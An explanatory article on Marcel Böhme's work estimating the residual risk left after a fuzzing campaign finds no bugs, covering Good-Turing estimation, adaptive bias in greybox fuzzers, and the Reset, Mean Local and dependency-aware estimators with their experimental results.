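# Marcel Böhme on residual risk: what a fuzzing campaign that found no bugs still leaves open

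## The question and the first answer: testing as sampling, 2018

Fuzzing is automated software testing in which a tool, the fuzzer, generates inputs, runs the program on each one and checks for failures such as crashes. One continuous run is called a fuzzing campaign. Engineers use fuzzing mainly to find security flaws. By 2018, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about ten trillion inputs a day for more than fifty open-source projects. When a campaign ends without a failure, the engineer has to decide how much to trust the result, because the program may still contain a bug. The residual risk is the probability that the next input would have revealed one.

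Marcel Böhme is a computer scientist who works on fuzzing and has tried since 2018 to quantify this risk. He was at Monash University in Australia when his 2021 paper on the subject appeared, and he joined the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany that September, according to his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2025). He now leads a laboratory at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, according to his current profile on the conference website Researchr.

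### How fuzzers work, and what a clean run leaves open

The simplest kind is the blackbox fuzzer, which generates inputs without using the results of earlier ones. It might produce random strings, build inputs from a grammar, or make random changes to a fixed set of sample files. Its method stays the same throughout, so every input comes from the same distribution.

A greybox fuzzer gets feedback from probes that the compiler adds to the program. The probes record which coverage elements each execution reaches, such as branches or basic blocks (stretches of code without a jump). If an input reaches something new, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed for further mutation. All seeds together form the corpus. Suppose a program rejects every file that does not begin with the right four bytes. Once a mutated file happens to have them, it enters the corpus, and later mutations can start from a file that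 passes the check. This changes the distribution of inputs during the run, so code that was very unlikely to be reached becomes more likely to be reached.

Both kinds need an oracle, a check that decides whether an execution counts as a failure. The crudest oracle checks only whether the program crashes. Sanitizers are finer. AddressSanitizer, for instance, makes a program crash as soon as it reads or writes memory it should not touch.

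A fuzzer shows something only about the inputs it ran, whereas a verifier that finishes without a counterexample shows something about all inputs. Edsger Dijkstra made this point about testing when he said that it can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is true even with full code coverage, because a division that fails only when one variable is zero will pass every test that reaches it with another value.

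Counting the clean inputs helps a little. After n trials without a failure, Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession puts the probability of a failure on the next trial at 1/(n + 2), provided that all failure probabilities were equally plausible at the outset. But for the same number of inputs, the rule gives the same probability for a fuzzing campaign that stopped reaching new code days ago and for one that still reaches some every minute, even though most engineers would trust the program tested in the first campaign more.

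### Inputs as samples, code as species

In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), Böhme turned to ecology for the missing information. An ecologist surveying the insects of a rain forest collects individuals, identifies their species, and has to infer something about the species that never turned up. Böhme proposed treating a fuzzing campaign as such a survey. Each input is a sampled individual, and its species is whatever the execution shows, such as a path, a branch or a bug. The question of residual risk then becomes how likely the next input is to show a new species, and biostatisticians have had good tools for estimating that for decades.

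The hypothesis behind those tools is that the rare species in the sample hold nearly all the information about the species missing from it. A branch that only one input in a hundred million reached shows that things this rare exist and that the campaign is only beginning to find them, while a branch that half of all inputs reach gives no information about undiscovered branches. Software suits the method in one respect, because a fuzzer can take a million samples in minutes. In a forest survey Böhme cites, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 arthropods from half a hectare.

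The framework's estimates cover only inputs that this fuzzer can generate with its settings and starting files. They also require that the probability of each species not change substantially during the campaign, which is true of a blackbox fuzzer by construction.

### Three quantities and their order

"Something new" can mean several things, and the later literature separates them. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the formal definitions. Let X be the set of everything that one execution shows, meaning the coverage elements it reaches plus the bug, if it triggers one. Let p(X) be the probability that the next input produces exactly this set, and let S be the set of everything the campaign has seen so far. Each quantity is a sum over all possible executions X:

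- Residual risk: add up p(X) for every X that contains a bug outside S.
- Discovery probability: add up p(X) for every X that contains anything at all outside S.
- Coverage rate: add up p(X) multiplied by the number of things in X that lie outside S.

The order follows from looking at a single execution. If it triggers an unseen bug, it has shown something new, because the bug itself counts as a species. So every execution that contributes to the residual risk contributes the same amount to the discovery probability, and some harmless executions contribute as well. If an execution shows something new, it shows at least one new thing, so its contribution to the coverage rate is at least as large again. Adding up over all executions preserves both comparisons:

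residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

These quantities can be far apart. Suppose one input in 10,000 would reach a function that no input has reached yet. Each input that reaches it executes all 40 of its branches, and one in a hundred of those inputs causes a crash. The residual risk is then one in a million, the discovery probability is one in 10,000, and the coverage rate is about 0.004. An engineer who can measure only the coverage rate has an upper bound on the risk that is 4,000 times too high. Relying on that bound is safe but leads to a lot of unnecessary fuzzing.

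In the 2018 experiments, each input belonged to exactly one species, so the discovery probability and the coverage rate were equal.

### The Good-Turing estimator

None of the three quantities can be observed, because they all depend on what did not occur in the campaign. The estimator Böhme borrowed goes back to Alan Turing's work on the German naval Enigma at Bletchley Park. Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a key entry that had not come up before. I. J. Good, who worked with him there, published the analysis in 1953. The estimate is the number of singletons (species with exactly one input in the campaign) divided by the number of inputs n.

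To see why this works, let p be the probability that any given input belongs to one particular species.

1. The chance that exactly one of n inputs belongs to the species is n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹: there are n positions for the one hit, and the other n − 1 inputs have to miss.
2. Dividing by n gives the species' expected contribution to the share of singletons, p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. The chance that the species is still unseen after n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it is, it adds p to the probability of a discovery. Its expected contribution to the unseen mass is therefore p · (1 − p)ⁿ.

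The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost exactly 1 for a rare species. For a common species the factor is smaller, but (1 − p)ⁿ is practically zero, so both contributions are negligible. Summed over all species, the expected share of singletons is slightly larger than the expected unseen mass, because 1 − p is never more than 1.

A more intuitive way to see this is to leave out each input of a finished campaign in turn and ask whether it would have been a discovery relative to all the others. It would have been one exactly when it holds a singleton. The estimator thus measures the discovery probability of a campaign that is one input shorter, as Lee and Böhme (2024) point out in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*. A shorter campaign has a little more left to discover, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. Where each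 input has one species, the average excess is at most 1/n, a bound that Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) quote from earlier work in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*.

Suppose a blackbox campaign has run 1,000,000 inputs and has 20 singletons. The Good-Turing estimate is 20/1,000,000 = 0.00002, or about one new element per 50,000 inputs. At 1,000 inputs a second, that is one every 50 seconds, so the campaign is far from exhausted. If ten further elements have been reached exactly twice, the leading term of Rajaraman and colleagues' error formula gives a typical random error of about 0.000006, nearly a third of the estimate. Laplace's rule would give 0.000001 for the same campaign, a twentieth of the Good-Turing figure. The two figures are compatible because Laplace's rule estimates the failure probability itself, while Good-Turing estimates an upper bound on it.

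If the distribution is fixed, simulation can check the estimator. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a textbook chapter with executable code, simulates the Enigma problem with 17,576 possible keys, some much more likely than others. After 2,000 messages there were 802 singletons, which gave an estimated probability of 0.401 that the next message would have a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 412 had a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000. The chapter repeats the comparison with random inputs to an HTML parser and again finds close agreement.

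A bug can also be in code that the campaign has already covered, like the division by zero above, so that triggering it reaches no new branch. Böhme handles this by splitting every species into the inputs that fail and the inputs that do not. A campaign without failures has seen only non-failing inputs, so the split changes none of its counts, and the same estimate applies to the finer division, in which every failing part is still undiscovered. But the estimate holds only on average over all possible campaigns, including those in which the bug turns up once and becomes a singleton itself. Suppose a program has a single path and a bug that one input in ten million triggers. After a million inputs, the campaign will most likely have no failure and no singleton, so the estimate will be zero even though some risk remains. This error is limited, at least for a blackbox fuzzer, because a frequent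 bug would probably have been found. A bug that three inputs in a million trigger has only a 5% chance of going undetected through a million inputs.

A second complication arises when each input has many species, as with branches. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of inputs then estimates the coverage rate, the largest of the three quantities. The 2018 paper instead divided the singletons by the total number of times any input reached any species. The result is the share of such hits that would be new, which can be far below the discovery probability and is not an upper bound on the risk. Later work, including The Fuzzing Book, divides by the number of inputs.

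### The experiments with AFL

Böhme tried the framework on AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), then the leading greybox fuzzer. He treated each execution path as a species. AFL counts executions that take the same branches a similar number of times as the same path, so each input has exactly one path.

The first experiment ran AFL for one week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use, with AddressSanitizer as the oracle. After 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392 paths and no crashes. At 12 hours, it had run 63.6 million inputs and had 447 singletons, which gives an estimated probability of 0.000007 that the next input finds a new path, or about one new path every minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had 95 singletons in 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate had dropped to 0.0000008, or one new path every 15 minutes.

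AFL's screen showed only the time since the last new path, which was misleading at both points in this run. It showed almost 18 minutes at 12 hours, when discoveries were still frequent, and 31 seconds at 24 hours, when they had become rare. In the twelve hours between, AFL found about 150 new paths, or roughly one every five minutes. As expected, this rate falls between the two Good-Turing figures.

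Böhme also compared Good-Turing with two simpler estimates of the discovery probability, both of which swung by orders of magnitude while the Good-Turing curve did not. The first is one divided by the number of inputs needed for the latest discovery. In the first day it jumped by up to four orders of magnitude, sometimes within seconds. The second takes the median over the last eleven discoveries, and it still swung by one to three orders of magnitude. It is also too high because it includes data from when discoveries were easier, and a longer window increases the error.

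The main study covered six programs from OSS-Fuzz, from a JSON parser with 44,000 lines of code to the network analyser Wireshark with 3.5 million. The others were libjpeg-turbo, the encryption library OpenSSL, the XML parser libxml2 and the video library FFmpeg. The study ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each program, 6,000 hours in all. After 96 hours, the Good-Turing estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude between programs, with libxml2 highest and the JSON parser lowest. Estimates from the ten runs on any one program stayed within one order of magnitude, so the estimate evidently depends much more on the program than on the luck of a particular run.

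Agreement among the ten runs does not show that the Good-Turing estimate was correct, since runs with the same error would agree just as well. The study did not compare this estimate with a true value, though it did make such a comparison for two related methods. One was Chao1, which estimates the total number of paths that a fuzzer could ever find. Its error fell below 10% within 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for OpenSSL and libxml2. However, the study used Chao1's own estimate at 100 hours as the true value, so some of this convergence was bound to happen. That reference value was also doubtful for libxml2, because the average campaign had 7,656 paths at 100 hours and 10,846 when Böhme let the runs continue to 800 hours.

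The other method forecasts how many paths the fuzzer will have found by a later time. These forecasts could be checked, and from 18 hours onwards those of up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the actual count for all six programs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because late in the campaign a forecast of no new paths would also have been within 2%. Between hours 48 and 100, even libxml2, which was still yielding plenty of new paths, gained only about 19 an hour on a base of some 7,000, or around 1% over four hours.

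Böhme concluded that the estimators performed well even though AFL adapts as it runs, which violates their assumption of a fixed distribution. He saw large errors in the first hours and sudden bursts of new paths that the estimators had not predicted. But he expected the problem to fade because AFL adds a seed only when it discovers something. As discoveries become rare, the corpus settles, and in the limit AFL becomes a blackbox fuzzer that mutates a fixed set of files. He called the study preliminary and asked for tests of the estimators on other greybox fuzzers.

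## The 2021 paper: why a fuzzer that learns makes the estimate too low

Böhme's 2018 study of AFL never compared the Good-Turing estimate with the true discovery probability. He made that comparison three years later with Danushka Liyanage, then his doctoral student at Monash, and Valentin Wüstholz of the software company ConsenSys. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) overturned his earlier optimism by showing that estimators made for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in a greybox campaign. If an engineer stops when such an estimate falls below the highest acceptable risk, the campaign may have to run orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

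Böhme and his co-authors call the cause adaptive bias. The estimators assume that all inputs come from one distribution, but a greybox fuzzer changes its distribution every time it adds a seed. The estimate ends up too low because a new seed can make a bug far more likely than it was for earlier inputs, and because repeatedly mutating that seed removes the singletons that the Good-Turing estimator counts.

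### A new seed can make a bug much more likely

In a talk, Böhme (2023) gave the example of a bug that only the input "bad!" triggers. A fuzzer that generates four random characters needs about four billion inputs to trigger it, since each character has 256 possible values. A fuzzer that starts from the seed "bad?" and changes one random character needs only about 1,000, since its chance of picking both the right position (1/4) and the right value (1/256) is 1 in 1,024. If the program checks the characters one at a time, a greybox fuzzer can find this seed by itself, because each correct character reaches a new branch and the fuzzer saves that input as a new seed.

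Now take a corpus with a single seed A, where one in a billion mutants of A triggers a bug. The fuzzer runs 100 million inputs without a failure. Then a mutant of A reaches new code and becomes seed B, and one in 10,000 mutants of B triggers the bug. Once the fuzzer picks B half the time, the chance of a failure on the next input is

½ · 1/1,000,000,000 + ½ · 1/10,000 ≈ 1/20,000

The residual risk has risen 50,000-fold, although the program hasn't changed and no input has failed. Laplace's rule uses only the number of clean inputs, so it still gives about 1 in 100 million, which is now 5,000 times too low. The 100 million inputs gave good evidence about the mutants of A but hardly any about the mutants of B.

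The Good-Turing estimator has the same weakness because it divides by the total number of inputs in the campaign. Most of those inputs may have been generated when the corpus was smaller and the fuzzer could hardly reach the code around the newest seeds.

### Repeated mutation removes the singletons

The numerator goes wrong as well. A branch is a singleton when an input first reaches it, and in a blackbox campaign it usually stays one for a long time. If the fuzzer needed a million inputs to reach the branch, it will need roughly another million to reach it again. During that time, the singleton correctly indicates that the fuzzer is still finding branches this rare.

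When an input reaches a new branch, a greybox fuzzer keeps the input and starts mutating it. Many of the mutants differ from it only in places that do not matter for the new branch, so they reach the branch too. If the fuzzer picks the new seed once in 100 inputs and half of its mutants still reach the branch, the second hit comes after about 200 inputs. The branch is then no longer a singleton, and the estimate falls. But the fuzzer is no less likely than before to find further branches, and if anything more likely, since it can now explore the code behind the new one.

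The Good-Turing estimator in effect leaves out one input at a time. This is fair in a blackbox campaign, because the other inputs would have been the same without the one left out. In a greybox campaign, many of the other inputs are mutants of that input and would not exist without it. Because they stay in the data, an input that made a real discovery looks as if it found nothing the others didn't.

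### Why the residual risk has no direct estimate

A campaign without failures contains no observation of a bug, so it doesn't allow the simplest approach, which would be to skip coverage and estimate the chance of a bug directly. Lee and Böhme call this a chicken-and-egg problem because measuring the risk exactly would require knowing which inputs trigger the unknown bugs, and the purpose of testing is to find those inputs.

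In a blackbox campaign, every input has the same chance of triggering a particular failure, so the inputs that ran without failing make a frequent bug unlikely. In a greybox campaign, that chance can change as the fuzzer learns. It can be one in a billion for most of the run and one in 20,000 at the end, and averaging over past inputs does not give the current value.

The discovery probability is easier to estimate because every campaign produces data on it, even if no input fails. Böhme and colleagues therefore use it as an upper bound on the residual risk. The bound depends only on the distribution that the next input comes from, so it holds at every moment of a greybox campaign, as long as the bug counts as something new in its own right or lies in code that the campaign has not reached.

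The bound also covers some of the risk from seeds that the fuzzer has yet to find. If one in a million mutants of A would become seed B, then the discovery probability before B appears is at least one in a million, which is at least a thousand times the residual risk of one in a billion. That margin is still too small, because the risk rises to 1 in 20,000 once the fuzzer uses B. An estimate of the risk for the next input therefore doesn't guarantee that the risk will stay that low as the campaign continues and the fuzzer learns more.

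### A greybox campaign as a sequence of blackbox campaigns

The distribution changes only when the fuzzer adds a seed to its corpus. Between additions, the fuzzer mutates a fixed corpus and so behaves like a blackbox fuzzer. Böhme and colleagues therefore model a greybox campaign as a sequence of blackbox campaigns, each ending when the fuzzer adds a seed. This divides the inputs into segments, and the assumption of a fixed distribution holds within each segment.

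The analysis then uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution changes from one segment to the next, according to *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021), a summary of the doctoral project to which the paper belongs. For two distributions P and Q, this divergence is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different. Under assumptions that Liyanage describes as realistic, the adaptive bias shrinks as the campaign generates more inputs.

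A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose the corpus has k seeds and the fuzzer picks each equally often. After it adds another seed, the old seeds still produce k/(k + 1) of all inputs. Each outcome is therefore at least k/(k + 1) times as likely as before, and the divergence of the old distribution from the new one is at most log((k + 1)/k). With natural logarithms, this is about 0.1 for ten seeds and about 0.001 for a thousand.

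This supports part of the argument from 2018, when Böhme expected the problem to fade as the corpus settled. But an engineer cannot tell from it when the bias is small enough to ignore. The divergence is also an average over everything the fuzzer does, and a rare bug hardly affects such an average. If the fuzzer already has 1,000 seeds and triggers a bug once in a billion inputs, adding a seed like B makes the bug 100 times more likely, or about one in ten million, while the divergence is still no more than 0.001.

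### The Reset estimator

The paper proposes two classes of estimators to correct the bias. The Reset estimator discards the counts from old segments. It looks only at the last α segments, where α is a number that the engineer chooses, and counts the coverage elements that exactly one input in those segments has reached. With α = 1, it looks only at what has happened since the fuzzer added its latest seed. In Lee and Böhme's restatement, the formula is

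Reset estimate = (singletons in the last α segments) / n

where n is the number of inputs in the whole campaign. If α covers all segments, this is the ordinary Good-Turing estimator. A small α keeps old counts out of the numerator but leaves little data, especially just after the fuzzer has added a seed.

Applying the Good-Turing estimator to the last segments alone would mean dividing by the number of inputs in those segments. Dividing a count from those segments by the number of inputs in the whole campaign can make the estimate far too low, even when the count is sound. Suppose a campaign has run a million inputs, the latest seed arrived 10,000 inputs ago, and five elements have been hit exactly once since then. Dividing by all inputs gives 0.000005, while dividing by the inputs since the latest seed gives 0.0005.

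Another error raises the estimate. An element with one hit in the window counts as a singleton even if earlier segments reached it thousands of times, so that it isn't rare in the campaign as a whole.

### The Mean Local estimator

The Mean Local estimator keeps all the data and sorts it by seed. If the fuzzer always mutates a given seed in the same way, the mutants of that seed come from a fixed distribution, however much the rest of the corpus changes. The estimator treats them as a small blackbox campaign with its own count of inputs and its own singletons. It makes one estimate for each seed and then averages these estimates, giving each seed a weight equal to the probability that the fuzzer will pick it next:

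Mean Local estimate = sum over all seeds t of q(t) · u(t)

Here q(t) is the probability of picking seed t, and u(t) is the local estimate for that seed. If n(t) is the number of inputs the fuzzer has made from t, the version based on Good-Turing has three rules:

- If some element has had exactly one hit from the mutants of t, u(t) is the number of such elements divided by n(t).
- If there is no such element, u(t) is 1/(n(t) + 2), as in Laplace's rule.
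- If the fuzzer has not yet used the seed, u(t) is 1.

Seeds without singletons need a separate rule because a seed with little data could otherwise appear to carry no risk. A seed with only three mutants might have no singletons by luck. Plain Good-Turing would then give it an estimate of zero, whereas Laplace's rule gives it 0.2.

Lee and Böhme's formula assigns unused seeds the value 1, but their discussion of results refers to 0.5, which is what 1/(n(t) + 2) gives for zero inputs. The choice can change the estimate by at most a factor of two. If 1% of the fuzzer's picks go to unused seeds, those seeds alone add 0.01 to the estimate with a value of 1, or 0.005 with a value of 0.5. Either amount would keep the estimate well above a threshold such as one in a million.

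A corpus of two seeds shows how the averaging works. The fuzzer has made 10,000 inputs from seed A, with two singletons, and 98 inputs from seed B, with none. It picks each seed half the time.

1. The local estimate for A is 2/10,000 = 0.0002.
2. The local estimate for B is 1/(98 + 2) = 0.01.
3. The Mean Local estimate is ½ · 0.0002 + ½ · 0.01 = 0.0051.

Pooling the data, regardless of which seed each input came from, gives 10,098 inputs. If mutants of B also reached one of A's two singletons several times, only one singleton is left. The Good-Turing estimate is then 1/10,098, or about 0.0001, which is some fifty times lower than the Mean Local estimate. Nearly all of the difference comes from seed B, which supplies half of all future inputs but less than 1% of the past ones, so the pooled estimate mostly reflects A.

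The figure of 0.0051 reflects how little the fuzzer has tried B and is not evidence that B is dangerous. After 9,998 mutants of B without a singleton, B's local estimate would be 0.0001 and the average would fall to 0.00015.

The Mean Local estimator also tends to overestimate for a reason unrelated to short records. Anything new to the whole campaign is new to every seed, but something new to one seed may already have been found through another. For example, a branch that other seeds reach all the time still counts as a singleton for seed t if only one mutant of t has reached it. The chance of finding something new to the seed is therefore at least as large as the chance of finding something new to the campaign. If the local estimates are accurate, their weighted average is an upper bound on the campaign's coverage rate, and therefore also on its discovery probability and residual risk.

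This caution requires more fuzzing. Suppose a fuzzer uses each of the 1,000 seeds in its corpus equally often and there are no singletons. After n inputs, each seed has produced n/1,000 of them, so each local estimate is about 1,000/n, and so is the average. The fuzzer has to run a billion inputs to bring the average down to one in a million, which takes more than eleven days at 1,000 inputs a second. Laplace's rule applied to the pooled data would give the same figure after a million inputs, or 17 minutes.

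Like any coverage rate, the estimate can also be too high to use as a probability. If a seed has had only one mutant so far and that mutant reached 500 branches, all 500 are singletons for that seed, and its local estimate is 500. The estimator also must keep a separate coverage record for every seed, which takes far more memory than a single record for the campaign.

### Simulations and experiments

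The researchers simulated blackbox and greybox fuzzing on programs whose probabilities they set themselves, so they could track quantities that nobody can observe in a real campaign. Liyanage shows a plot of the discovery probability and the probability of triggering a certain bug over the first 10,000 inputs of a greybox campaign. The probability of triggering the bug rises as the fuzzer adds seeds. This confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in real software.

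For real programs, the researchers used LibFuzzer, a greybox fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, and modified it to calculate the true discovery probability during a run. They could then compare this value with classical estimates such as Good-Turing and Laplace. The test programs included six open-source libraries:

- FreeType, which renders fonts
- JsonCpp, which parses JSON files
- libpcap, which captures network traffic
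- libpng, which reads images
- libxml2, which parses XML files
- zlib, which compresses data

None of the libraries crashed in the first billion inputs, so the estimates came from long campaigns without a bug, which is the situation that matters here. The libraries also differ widely in size. In Lee and Böhme's later count, zlib has about 1,800 basic blocks and libxml2 has about 94,000.

The classical estimators substantially underestimated the residual risk. Liyanage considers this worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate gives false confidence in the program, while an overestimate only wastes computing time.

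The Mean Local estimators performed best. According to Liyanage, the Good-Turing version almost never fell below the true discovery probability and had the lowest variance. Lee and Böhme write that the Reset estimator sometimes fell below it in the 2021 results. When they later retested both estimators, they found much larger errors.

Böhme and colleagues concluded that, with the new estimators, an engineer "can decide with confidence when to abort the campaign", which is a stronger claim than the theory supports. Liyanage calls the corrections "engineering approaches" that rest on strong intuitions but lack a full statistical justification, and planned to develop estimators with a firmer basis. The intuitions are good, and for Mean Local the direction of the error follows from how it counts singletons. But the evidence that the estimates are close enough to be useful comes from experiments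 with one fuzzer on a small set of programs.

In the same experiments, the discovery probability fell in nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so every tenfold increase in the number of inputs divided it by roughly the same factor. Liyanage reports that the researchers fitted such lines to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs, and that for most programs the lines explained more than 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the true value. An engineer could therefore use a very short run to forecast how long a campaign will take to reach a given discovery probability.

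Suppose a program's discovery probability falls by a factor of five with each tenfold increase in inputs. Going from 10,000 to a billion inputs takes five tenfold steps, so the probability falls by a factor of 5⁵, or about 3,000. If the true values are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the unexplained 3% of the variance means the forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. That would be accurate enough for planning a campaign.

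Because of the straight line, an estimate that is too low can also cut a campaign short by orders of magnitude. If the estimate is 100 times too low, it reaches the engineer's threshold when the true discovery probability is still 100 times above it. With the same factor of five for each tenfold increase in the number of inputs, lowering the true probability to the threshold takes almost three more tenfold increases, so an engineer who stopped the campaign after one day should have run it for about two years.

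## Retests and new estimators, 2023 to 2026

After the 2021 paper, Böhme and his colleagues studied two related questions before returning to residual risk: how much code a fuzzer can reach at all, and how quickly it will still be finding new code at some later time.

Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, examined week-long campaigns of 11 fuzzers on 32 open-source programs, which took more than a century of processor time. Coverage had levelled off for only one program, a JSON parser. For most of the others, each tenfold increase in running time added about the same number of branches. The researchers then ran AFL++, the successor to AFL, on six real programs and tried seven ecological estimators of total reachable coverage. Most of the estimates were "false peaks", which the fuzzer later exceeded. After one day on FreeType, for example, the estimates ranged from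 6,439 to 7,068 basic blocks, but within a week AFL++ had reached 7,204.

Adaptive bias cannot fully explain the poor estimates. When the researchers resampled from the recorded hit counts, which gives a fixed distribution, the estimates were still poor until the campaign reached at least a tenth of the length needed to reach everything. The total depends on elements so rare that they do not appear in the sample. A discovery probability of one in a million may come from one missing branch or from a thousand branches that are each a thousand times rarer. Residual risk is easier to estimate because it depends on the combined probability of the missing elements, not on their number.

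Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, predicted the future coverage rate. Their method divides a greybox campaign into 15-minute intervals and shuffles the order within a stretch of them. Shuffling keeps the hit counts but removes any trend, so the stretch can be treated as a blackbox campaign and the usual estimator applies. The method repeats this for many stretches, fits a straight line to the estimates on a log-log plot and extends it. In tests on five programs, its error was at least ten times lower than that of an existing ecological method on all but readelf, a tool that displays the contents of executable files. Predicting when the rate would fall to a chosen value was harder. The new method was significantly better on three programs, and even on those the actual rate at the predicted time typically missed the target by 53% to 85%.

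### Why one input can create hundreds of singletons

Lee and Böhme presented *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. The paper addresses an error in the Good-Turing estimate, which is far above the discovery probability when each input reaches many coverage elements. This error is unrelated to adaptive bias and occurs even in blackbox campaigns.

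Coverage elements depend on one another. The first input to pass a check also runs the code behind it and any functions that code calls. If this covers 1,000 new basic blocks, all 1,000 become singletons at once, although the fuzzer has made only one discovery.

Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program that has four singletons after 99 inputs. The 100th input enters a region with paths about 1,000 blocks long, and the number of singletons jumps to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which as a coverage rate would mean about ten new blocks per input but is meaningless as a probability because it exceeds 1. The estimate then falls slowly with further inputs. It rises again, from 5.39 to 8.07, when the 190th input enters the same region by a partly different path and the number of singletons grows by about 500.

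The dependency-aware estimator counts inputs instead of coverage elements:

Dependency-aware estimate = (inputs that contain at least one singleton) / n

In the example, the 100th input raises the number of such inputs from two to three and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03. The estimate can never exceed 1, because such inputs cannot outnumber all inputs. The statisticians M.-C. Ma and Anne Chao devised the method in 1993 for Chinese poems, where characters also tend to appear together.

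Leaving out one input at a time, as with Good-Turing, shows why the estimate should count inputs that contain singletons. The left-out input would have been a discovery exactly when it contains at least one singleton. In a blackbox campaign, the expected value of the estimate therefore equals the discovery probability after n − 1 inputs.

Lee and Böhme calculate the estimate by grouping singletons, the blocks that only one input has reached, according to which input reached them. If an input reaches 40 new blocks, they form one group. If a later input reaches 39 of them, the group shrinks to one block but still counts. When another input reaches the last block, the group disappears. Each remaining group corresponds to exactly one input with a singleton, so the estimate requires only the number of groups, and memory use doesn't grow with the number of inputs. The obvious alternative is to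 store which blocks each input reached and look for singletons at the end. For libpcap, with 14,355 blocks and 468 million inputs in a day, that table would have more than six trillion entries.

The tool can also leave some blocks unmonitored. If an "if" condition is a singleton, so is the block that ran directly after it, provided that the program can reach that block only through the condition. Monitoring the condition as well therefore adds no information. This let Lee and Böhme drop 43% of the blocks on average, and the fuzzer ran 1.8 times as fast. Researchr lists a later paper by Böhme for the ASE conference in 2026, under a title that begins *Accurate and Low-Cost Residual Risk Assessment*.

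### Accuracy in blackbox campaigns

To test the estimator, Lee and Böhme turned AFL++ into a blackbox fuzzer by switching off its coverage feedback. They ran 20 campaigns on each of eight programs: the six libraries from the 2021 study, libjpeg and the database SQLite. They made estimates during the first 24 hours, then let the fuzzer run for another 24 to obtain a reference value. The reference value after n inputs is the share of the next n inputs that reach something the first n did not.

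After 24 hours, one FreeType campaign had 425 singletons in 59 groups, and in an equally long continuation 58 inputs reached something new. All three numbers have the same denominator, so they can be compared directly. The Good-Turing estimate, based on the singletons, was more than seven times too high, and the dependency-aware estimate, based on the groups, was off by 2%.

Across the eight programs, the median error of the new estimator was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. The improvement was greatest on large programs with long executions. On SQLite the error fell to 2% of Good-Turing's, but on libpng it was still 95%. The libpng campaigns soon had few singletons left, and most were alone in their group. After six hours, one campaign had nine singletons in nine groups, but only one input in the continuation found anything new. Both estimates were therefore nine times too high, though errors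 like this are expected with such small counts.

An engineer would notice the improvement mainly in deciding when to stop fuzzing. On SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes on average. The dependency-aware estimate reached that threshold after 7.2 minutes, whereas the Good-Turing estimate took almost six hours. Over all programs and thresholds, the dependency-aware estimator's error in stopping time was about one-seventh of Good-Turing's.

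Libpcap was the main exception. According to the reference value, its discovery probability fell below one in 100 million after 1.6 minutes, but the new estimator took more than nine hours to reach that threshold and Good-Turing took thirteen. Much of this gap comes from the set-up. When no singletons were left, the researchers entered a count of one to avoid an estimate of zero, so neither estimate could fall below 1/n, where n is the number of inputs generated so far. At libpcap's speed, 1/n takes about five hours to reach one in 100 million. The reference value is also doubtful. If a continuation had no discoveries, the researchers used the smallest non-zero value from the whole campaign, but about half a million inputs without a discovery are too few to show that the probability is below one in 100 million.

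Good-Turing's overestimate gave the engineer a safety margin over the discovery probability. The new estimator is more accurate but has practically no such margin, so it will sometimes be too low. After one hour, the FreeType campaign had 57 groups, but 61 inputs in the continuation found something new. On libxml2, the estimate reached one in a thousand after 57 minutes on average, about two minutes too early. These errors are small, and the residual risk is lower than the discovery probability, which leaves another margin.

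### The test on known bugs

Lee and Böhme measured that remaining margin on four programs with bugs that a blackbox fuzzer can find within 24 hours: the 3D model importer Assimp, the file-type detector File, the text-layout library HarfBuzz and an old version of libxml2. The campaigns triggered between four and six different crashes on average. From these crashes, they worked out the probability of each bug, added up the probabilities of those the fuzzer had yet to find, and compared the sum with the estimates.

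The dependency-aware estimate was still too high by a factor of roughly 40 on File, 50 on Assimp, 110 on libxml2 and 350 on HarfBuzz. The Good-Turing estimate was too high by factors of about 125 to 3,600. Lee and Böhme describe the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 3 to 20 by their averages.

Most of the remaining error is a real difference between the discovery probability and the residual risk, so a better estimator of the discovery probability would hardly reduce it. Most inputs that reach new code do not trigger a bug, and coverage data cannot show which ones will. Without information about where the bugs are, the discovery probability is the best possible upper bound on the risk. The test covers only four programs with five campaigns each. It also counts bugs that never appeared as zero risk, which makes the estimates look somewhat worse than they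 are.

### The greybox retest

The same paper tested the 2021 estimators again on greybox campaigns with AFL++, running 20 campaigns of 24 hours on each of the eight programs from the blackbox test. It also introduced a dependency-aware version of Mean Local, which replaces each seed's number of singletons with its number of singleton groups. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means ten times too high and −2 means a hundred times too low.

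| Program | Reset | Mean Local | Dependency-aware Mean Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | −2.26 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| FreeType | −2.49 | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| libxml2 | −2.01 | 1.88 | 1.18 |
| libjpeg | −3.87 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| zlib | −3.93 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
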